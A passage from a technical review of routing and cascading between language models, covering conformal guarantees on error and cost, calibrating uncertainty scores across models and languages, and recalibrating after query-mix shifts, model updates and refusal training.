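For Mixtral on MMLU, C is 1.10 at a 20% limit, which even a weak gate can reach, but it would be 5.2 at a 5% limit. The AUROC for telling safe queries from unsafe ones was only 0.678 for the MMLU gate and 0.578 for the GSM8K gate. Gates this weak may still find a small group of very safe queries, but they can't route most traffic under a strict limit.

### Choosing several models from the prompt

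A router can select more than one model when it is uncertain which will be right. *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this using an existing router that scores each candidate model for a query. RACER runs every model whose score passes a calibrated cutoff and combines their answers by a vote. It also scores an imaginary "null" model, which counts as the right choice when every real model would fail. If no real model passes the cutoff, the system abstains. The scores RACER uses to select models come from the query, although Uddin and Bauer class it as a method that needs model outputs.

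RACER guarantees that, on average over calibration sets, the chance of selecting no correct model is at most α. Adding models to the set cannot raise this chance, so the loss is monotone and the standard proof of conformal risk control applies. The final answer has no such guarantee, because a correct model can lose the vote. If a set contains the null model and some real models, and all the real models are wrong, the set still counts as a success even though the system gives a wrong answer.

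Hao and colleagues tested RACER with seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With the strongest base router, RACER averaged 62.1% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 60.9% for that router alone and 57.1% for the best single model used on all four. Picking the best model for each benchmark would also have averaged 62.1%, so RACER mainly helps when an operator doesn't know what kind of query to expect. It used up to 58.6% fewer model calls than running all seven models, but more calls than a router that picks one model.

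### A guarantee on cost

*C3PO* (Valkanas, Pal and colleagues, 2025) limits spending instead of errors. It sets the thresholds of a cascade that always answers, using the agreement among several sampled answers as each model's confidence. It guarantees that a new query costs more than a budget C* with probability at most α.

The method needs no labelled data. It uses one set of questions to measure how often the cascade's answer differs from that of its most powerful model, and another to record what each question costs. For every combination of thresholds on a grid, it sorts the N recorded costs in ascending order and checks whether the cost in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, is within the budget. Among the combinations that pass, it picks the one with the least disagreement.

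With 99 calibration queries and α at 10%, the 90th lowest cost must be within the budget. In the thousand-query example, a query costs 1 unit if A answers and 11 if it reaches B. A budget of 5 units would therefore allow at most 9 of the 99 to reach B. The limit applies to individual queries, so an operator with a monthly budget would need to limit the average cost instead.

In 300 runs across 15 datasets, two cascades and several budgets, the share of queries over budget exceeded α only once. Valkanas and colleagues note that the rule can be too cautious and leave some of the budget unused. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, the Llama cascade reached 62.5% accuracy at $0.0019 per question, while the largest model alone, with a vote over several samples, reached 57% at $0.0053.

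The corresponding bound on quality is weak. With three models, ten settings per threshold and 150 unlabelled questions, the cascade's rate of disagreement with its largest model could still be up to 32 percentage points higher than under the best thresholds within the budget. Agreement is also an imperfect substitute for correctness, since it counts as a success when both models give the same wrong answer. An operator with an error target still needs labelled queries.

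*Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses prediction sets in a cascade, passing a query to the next model unless the current model's set has exactly one option. With K models, it guarantees that the final set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − Kα, which is 90% for two models at α = 5%. Unlike C3PO, it needs labelled data.

### Prompt-only routers compared with cascades

A rule that uses both the prompt and model A's answer can always make as few errors as one that uses only the prompt, because it can ignore the answer. A prompt-only router's only possible advantage is therefore saving money or time. When both methods send the same share of queries to model B, the router saves the cost of running A on that share.

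In the thousand-query example, if B accepts everything, the cascade passes 600 queries to B, costs 7,000 units and has an error rate of 22.4%. A prompt-only router with the same budget can send 667 queries to B. If it picks them at random, its error rate is 26.5%. To match the cascade, it must reduce that by 4.1 points by judging difficulty from the text, which is hard when A is this cheap.

A cascade costs less than B alone only if the share of queries on which it stops at A exceeds d₁/d₂, the ratio of A's cost to B's. In the example, A answers 40% of queries and costs a tenth as much as B, so the condition holds. It would fail if A cost half as much as B. Sampling ten further answers to score A's output would raise A's cost from 1 unit to about 11, which is more than B's, so the cascade could no longer save money.

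Measurements support both designs. Bouchard found that two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. But in an earlier version of the paper, Bouchard reported that a simple router, which chose a model before any had answered, beat the best cascade on four of five datasets. Bouchard attributed this to the cascade having to pay for the cheap model first.

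Often neither design is worth using. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that a large model alone typically beats a cascade once a wrong answer costs as little as $0.10. Uddin and Bauer's figures give a similar estimate for prompt-only routing. Sending an MMLU question to Mixtral saves about $0.031, but on 19.1% of those questions Mixtral is wrong and GPT-4 would have been right. Ignoring the questions that only Mixtral gets right, routing loses money if an error costs more than about $0.16. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* also supports simpler systems, using a theoretical model of a provider minimising its costs and users who may re-prompt or give up. In nearly all cases, the provider's best policy is a fixed one with no cascading.

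A prompt-only router is least suitable when the error target is strict and the system can abstain. It has to predict from the prompt alone which queries the chosen model will get wrong, and it can't withhold an answer that looks doubtful. Combining routing with cascading avoids this. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025) developed one such method, cascade routing, in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*. In the 2024 version of the paper, it improved performance over other methods by up to 8% on RouterBench and 14% on SWE-Bench, a test of software repairs. It depends on good estimates of quality both before and after a model answers.

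A simple system with abstention could route each query to one model and then apply that model's threshold to its answer. Uddin and Bauer suggest a similar combination as future work. An operator could certify this system with the same tests used for a cascade, by counting answers and errors for each combination of router cutoff and model thresholds.

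## Uncertainty scores that differ between models, groups and times

The same uncertainty score can correspond to different error rates for different models. In the thousand-query example, A gets 66.7% of its high-score answers wrong and B gets 46.7% wrong. A search over joint thresholds accounts for this difference because it counts the errors for each combination of thresholds directly. The difference causes problems when an operator applies one cutoff to several models, compares two models' scores on the same query, or keeps old thresholds after the queries or models have changed.

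### The same score from different models

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) used the negative log-probability of the chosen option as the uncertainty score for three small models on the same science questions. At a 10% error target, Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B 69.5% and Gemma-3-4B 29.4%. Gemma was less accurate than the others, and it also spread its probability more widely, even on questions it got right.

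Setting one cutoff from the models' pooled data doesn't solve the problem, because the cutoff then depends on which models are in the pool. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), four models shared one cutoff on the probability of an option. Removing Llama from the pool lowered the cutoff from 0.000388 to 0.000098.

Calibration, which converts each model's scores to estimated probabilities, makes scores easier to compare between models. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) routes queries between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters by the difference in their confidence. Rescaling each model's confidence first, with a constant fitted to data, improved accuracy on all five datasets, whatever share of queries the small model kept. Calibration can help because rescaling the two models by different amounts changes how queries rank by the difference in confidence,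 although it doesn't change how they rank by either model's confidence alone.

### Calibrating a model on the queries it receives

Probabilities that are right over all queries can still be wrong in a cascade, because of the selection effect. In the example, B's error rate at each score depends on A's threshold:

| A accepts | Queries that reach B | B wrong at low scores | B wrong at high scores |
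|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,000 | 7.3% of 550 | 46.7% of 450 |
| low scores | 600 | 13.6% of 250 | 48.6% of 350 |
| low and middle scores | 300 | 25.0% of 100 | 55.0% of 200 |

The operator recalibrates B by fitting its error probabilities only on the calibration queries that A rejects. The operator has to repeat the fit each time A's threshold changes.

The number of new labels needed to change A's threshold depends on what the operator has recorded. If B has answered every calibration query, the operator needs no new labels and can select different records instead. However, the estimates become less precise as fewer queries are selected. The standard error of B's low-score error rate is 1.1 percentage points with all 550 queries, 2.2 with 250 and 4.3 with 100. To get back to 250 low-score queries after A starts accepting middle scores, the operator would need 2,500 labelled queries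 instead of 1,000. An operator who saved money by running B only on the queries A rejected can loosen A's threshold without new labels. Tightening it would send B queries that have no graded answers from B, up to 400 in the example.

Using the same labels to set A's threshold and then B's also weakens the statistical guarantee, because A's threshold determines which queries count for B. Salem and colleagues had this problem with a system that tries the threshold for a question's narrowest group first, then those for broader groups, and calibrates each broader threshold on the questions still unanswered. Splitting the labels between the levels restores the guarantee, but it lowered coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points across models on the science questions, and by up to about 14 points in simulations with three levels. Reusing the labels did not break the error limit significantly more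 often, so the practical risk may be small for a short cascade. Splitting 1,000 labels evenly in a two-model cascade would leave B with 500, of which about 300 would be for queries that A leaves unanswered.

### Calibrated error probabilities in UCCI

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) calibrates the small model's uncertainty score before the operator chooses a threshold. The score is one minus the average difference between the two highest next-token probabilities, taken over all tokens. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, turns the score into an estimated chance of error. The operator then picks the cheapest threshold that meets an accuracy target on validation data, and the system never abstains.

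The data were 75,000 labelled searches from a photo management system. The models had to extract details such as the camera, lens and aperture. Kotte used 22,500 searches for calibration, 15,000 for choosing the threshold and 37,500 for testing, with models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. The large model took 3.02 times as long per query, and running time served as the cost. On F1, an accuracy measure that combines missed and false details, the small model scored 0.847 and the large one 0.932. The table compares methods at an F1 of 0.91:

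| Method | Cost per query | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 3.02 | – |
| Threshold on entropy | 2.31 | 24% |
| Learned threshold in the style of FrugalGPT | 2.24 | 26% |
| Conformal threshold on the raw margin score | 2.18 | 28% |
| UCCI | 2.08 | 31% |

These savings are overstated for a cascade because Kotte's formula includes only the large model's cost for a passed-on query, although the small model must run first to produce the score. The reported cost implies that the system passed on about 53% of the queries. With both runs counted, UCCI would cost about 2.61 per query and save 13%.

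Calibration also can't explain UCCI's advantage over the raw margin score. Isotonic regression doesn't reverse the order of any two queries, so every threshold on the calibrated score has an equivalent threshold on the raw one. Routing with either score should cost about the same at the same F1. For a single threshold on a single score, these results don't support Kotte's conclusion that calibration deserves more engineering effort than threshold tuning.

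The calibrated probabilities may still be useful in a system that compares several models. Calibration reduced the average gap between estimated and actual error rates from 0.12 to 0.03, though Kotte measured this on the data used for the fit. The selection effect was very small on these searches, where the large model's F1 was 0.928 on passed-on queries and 0.932 overall. An operator can make the same comparison on any cascade before relying on probabilities fitted to all queries.

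### Good rankings with thresholds that transfer poorly

A score can rank answers well within each type of question and still need a different threshold for each type. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues tested this on twelve models that take images and text, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). For each model and score, they fitted one threshold to a mixture of up to 60 questions from each benchmark. They then applied it unchanged to every benchmark and measured how often it correctly classified answers as right or wrong.

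P(True) ranked short answers better than the highest token entropy in the answer did, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.62. But its fixed threshold sorted 64.3% of answers correctly, compared with 68.2% for entropy. Accepting every answer would have been right 62.0% of the time.

The best score also depended on answer length. On short answers, token entropy did nearly as well as the best method if the model produced a second answer at a higher sampling temperature. P(True) did best on single sentences. On longer answers, a variant of semantic entropy had the highest AUROC, but P(True) had higher coverage at a 20% error limit. P(True) also improved with model size, from an average AUROC of 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while the semantic entropy variant stayed about the same. A small and a large model in the same cascade may therefore need different scores, and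 their raw values aren't comparable.

Seifi and colleagues chose the score and its threshold according to answer length. This sorted 72.1% of answers correctly on average, compared with 70.2% for the best single score, and took about a fifth of the computation. Fitting one probability map per score to the mixed questions didn't help much. The probabilities were about as well calibrated as a constant guess at the error rate, and they couldn't correct confident wrong answers.

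Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, found a larger difference between two scores with almost identical rankings. They used *Learn then Test* to certify a threshold for each score at a 10% error target, then applied it to nine test sets that differed from the calibration data, with three training runs each. For Qwen3-0.6B, the highest option probability missed the target in 15 of 27 tests and averaged 16.0% error, while a learned score missed it in 5 and averaged 6.4%. The learned score accounts for the number of options, which ranged up to 77. A top probability of 0.6 probably means something different with 77 options than with two. An operator who expects varied queries should therefore test the threshold on each type of query as well as comparing AUROCs.

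### One threshold for 51 languages

Different groups of users can also get very different coverage from the same threshold. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models that return a probability for each option. The models were given 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and chose among 59 intents, such as setting an alarm. The system accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed the request to a person. The researchers specified the main analysis before collecting the data.

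On one request for the time, OpenAI's model gave the correct intent a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so the system accepted only the English answer. The table gives the overall results. For requests that the model got right in both English and another language, the "paired gap" is how much more often the system accepted the English version, averaged over the 50 other languages.

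| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Swahili, translated into English | 58% | 72% | 76% |
| Paired gap | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Paired gap after translation | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| English lead in coverage at a 5% error target | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |
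| The same lead after translation | 13.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |

English had the highest coverage on all three models. Selective error was at most 8.2% in any language, so checking errors alone would have missed most of the difference between languages.

The English requests were the originals and the rest were translations, which could have favoured English. Yao and colleagues therefore also used requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. The system still accepted the English translations 25 to 33 percentage points more often on requests the model got right in both versions.

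Translating requests into English before routing nearly removes the paired gap at the 0.9 cutoff. It helps less when each language has its own cutoff fitted to a 5% error target, as the last two rows show. English still leads in that case because the models separate right answers from wrong ones less well in many other languages, even after translation. Translation also raised selective error in Swahili from 5.8% to 7.1% on OpenAI's model, as more answers passed the cutoff.

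An operator might want to lower the confidence cutoff for Swahili, and so accept higher uncertainty scores, because the system turns away many correct answers. For 32% of all Swahili requests, OpenAI's model chose the correct intent but the system did not accept the answer, compared with 22% of all English requests. But a lower cutoff also admits wrong answers, and the operator can't tell how many from the error rate at 0.9. In a smaller test, the researchers fitted a cutoff of 0.74 to English requests and applied it to every language. Selective error exceeded 5% in 12 of the 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian, though each figure is based on at most 67 requests. The operator has to label requests in the target language and measure the error at the new cutoff.

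Fitting a reliable cutoff for each language takes a few hundred labels per language. With 83 labels per language, cutoffs fitted without a statistical test missed the 5% target about half the time. With 300, a fixed-sequence test certified a cutoff in 63% of cases for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. With 500, those rates rose to 87%, 78% and 18%.

In a cascade, lower confidence in a language also sends more queries to the larger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of small and larger models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system sent the half of all queries with the lowest confidence to the larger model. The share sent differed between languages by up to 30.3 percentage points, and English most often had the lowest share. Sending the same share in every language removed the difference, and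 overall accuracy did not change significantly in seven of nine settings.

For some tasks, confidence was of little use in any language. On questions testing knowledge and reasoning, the AUROC for finding errors that the larger model would correct was 0.51, close to chance. Even in the most confident fifth of these answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. Separate thresholds for each language would not fix such poor ranking.

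### Searching with thresholds for each group

Setting a separate threshold for each of M models in each of G groups requires M × G thresholds. If each group must meet the error target by itself, its thresholds can be chosen independently of the other groups', so the number of combinations to search grows only in proportion to G. With two models, four languages and 40 possible values per threshold, there are 4 × 40² = 6,400 combinations. If the target applies only to the overall error, a strict threshold in one language can allow a looser one in another. All eight thresholds must then be searched together, which gives 40⁸, or about 6.6 trillion, combinations.

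The penalty method from the search section avoids most of this growth. For a fixed abstention penalty c, the total penalty is a sum over groups, so the program can minimise it separately for each group and then vary c for all groups together. The method may still miss combinations that no value of c selects.

Reducing the number of labels is harder. Two models with 40 settings per threshold give 1,600 threshold combinations, so a Bonferroni correction across 51 languages covers 81,600 tests. At a 5% error target and a failure probability of 10%, a combination that makes no errors needs at least 266 answers to pass, compared with 189 when all languages form a single group. That is over 13,500 answers across the 51 languages, and the queries the system declines also need labels. An operator may therefore have to combine similar languages into larger groups, which again hides differences within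 a group.

### When the mix of queries changes

The guarantees in earlier sections assume that calibration and live queries are exchangeable. A change in the mix of query types breaks this assumption, even if no model changes and each type keeps its error rate. Suppose that in the example the number of queries on which both models score low falls from 300 to 100, and everything else stays the same. With both models accepting low scores, the system gives 450 answers, of which 46 are wrong. Selective error rises from 8.3% to 10.2%, above a 10% target.

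Salem and colleagues tested whether a single threshold still works when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. They calibrated it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the test questions hard. Error exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty group, error stayed within the target in every trial. This test defined difficulty by the model's own score, which could have exaggerated the effect. When difficulty was defined by another model's score, the single threshold still missed the target in 31% to 39% of trials across three models, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

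A completely new kind of query is harder to handle. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes how, on degraded inputs, a cascade's small model may accept queries it should pass on, which adds errors, or pass on too many, which adds cost. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, even the most confident 5% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time on two unfamiliar tasks with many options, so no threshold on that score could have given useful coverage.

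Prompt-only routers can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar queries. In *LLM Router* (2026), a router trained on science and engineering questions lost 0.74 percentage points of accuracy on the humanities and social sciences. It lost 11.43 points when a whole set of difficult questions was left out of its training data. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that few routing methods have been tested in this way. One exception is *RouteNLP* (2026), a cascade with conformal thresholds, which exceeded its 5% target on queries from new domains.

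Monitoring can detect some changes without labels. In windows of 50 queries, Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model predicted each answer against the usual frequencies. This method detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of correct answers, which detectors based on confidence or on the text missed. Detecting a change doesn't provide new thresholds, however. Switching to a cautious threshold for unfamiliar inputs made little difference in their tests, partly because that threshold was often no stricter than the normal one.

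Setting a new threshold for different questions requires new labels. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B to a different set of questions, 25 labels were too few to certify any threshold. The model answered 27.7% of questions with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100, and 70.4% with 500, which was about as many as with a full calibration set.

Online recalibration instead adjusts the rule continuously. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) updates an abstention rule after each query from partial yes-or-no feedback, and aims to control selective error over the whole run even if an adversary chooses the queries. Applying this to joint thresholds would be harder because users of a cascade can judge only the answer they receive. When A's answer is accepted, their feedback gives no information about what B would have answered. The operator could run B on a random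 sample of those queries, at extra cost.

### When one model is replaced

Replacing one model can make every threshold in the cascade wrong, even if the new model is better. Suppose a provider updates A in the example. The new version is more confident, so A's old threshold now accepts queries that used to have middle scores as well as those with low scores. It is also more accurate and makes 60 errors on these 700 queries instead of 95. B hasn't changed, but it now receives only the 300 hardest queries, and 25 of its 100 accepted answers are wrong. The system now gives 800 answers, of which 85 (10.6%) are wrong, compared with 8.3% before the update.

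Real model updates shift scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing DeepSeek's v4-flash with v4-pro as a judge raised the average score of the same 48 items from 4.75 to 5.48, while the acceptance threshold stayed at 6.0. In three families of open models, moving to a new version also changed which items ranked in the top 30% more than rerunning the same version did.

Uncertainty thresholds can fail after a model is fine-tuned, even when its accuracy stays stable. *Continual Calibration (2026)* tracked coverage, which is how often a conformal prediction set contained the right answer, as a model went through several rounds of fine-tuning. Average coverage fell from 90% to 67% after the first round, while accuracy stayed within five points of its starting level. Over the whole sequence, coverage fell by 33.1 points with the old cutoffs. Recalibrating on scores pooled from all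 tasks reduced the loss to 5.6 points, and recalibrating separately for each task, using 200 saved examples per task, reduced it to 1.8.

Changing the prompt can make an old threshold unreliable, just as changing the model can. Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old threshold. Selective error rose to 20.3%, against a target of 10%. Recalibration brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A more formal wording of the original prompt hardly changed the error.

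The safest procedure is to finish calibration before the new model goes live. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends freezing the updated model, collecting and scoring a fresh calibration set, and only then deploying it. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a swap between two Qwen models in which the incoming model's threshold had been set beforehand from its own calibration data. For a cascade, the operator must also search again for the other models' thresholds. If the mix of queries is the same, the operator can reuse the unchanged models' recorded answers and grade only the new model's answers. Reusing one calibration set to choose among many updates would gradually weaken the guarantee, so the final test should use fresh queries.

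### Thresholds compared with refusal training

A developer can train a model to refuse questions it would get wrong instead of applying a threshold to its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at matched coverage in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They set the threshold on the original model so that it answered the same share of questions as the refusal-trained model.

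At a fixed coverage c, refusal training can lower selective error by giving better answers or by choosing better which questions to refuse. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

selective error = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong.

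Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it refuses 300 questions, including 240 that it originally got wrong, and makes 35 fewer errors on the other 700. It then makes 400 − 240 − 35 = 125 errors in 700 answers, a selective error of 17.9%. With the same refusals but no better answers, selective error would be 22.9%.

The main comparison used TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that scores a right answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models refused wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a threshold on the answer's log-probability. When the threshold used a good uncertainty score, TruthRL's remaining advantage therefore came from better answers, which contributed 5.1 percentage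 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly and applied a threshold afterwards. When the score came from a small classifier on the model's internal activations, selective error was 1.5 points lower on average than with TruthRL and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other refusal methods. The advantage over TruthRL came from the one reasoning model; on the two standard models, TruthRL's selective error was 0.3 points lower on average.

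Thresholds have a clearer advantage in the control they give an operator. Training TruthRL with three different rewards for refusing changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. An operator can apply a threshold to the answers of a refusal-trained model, but this only lowers coverage further. In a cascade, A's best threshold depends on B and on the error target, so an operator has little to adjust when a model's refusal rate is nearly fixed.

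Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier kept most of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but only because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model.
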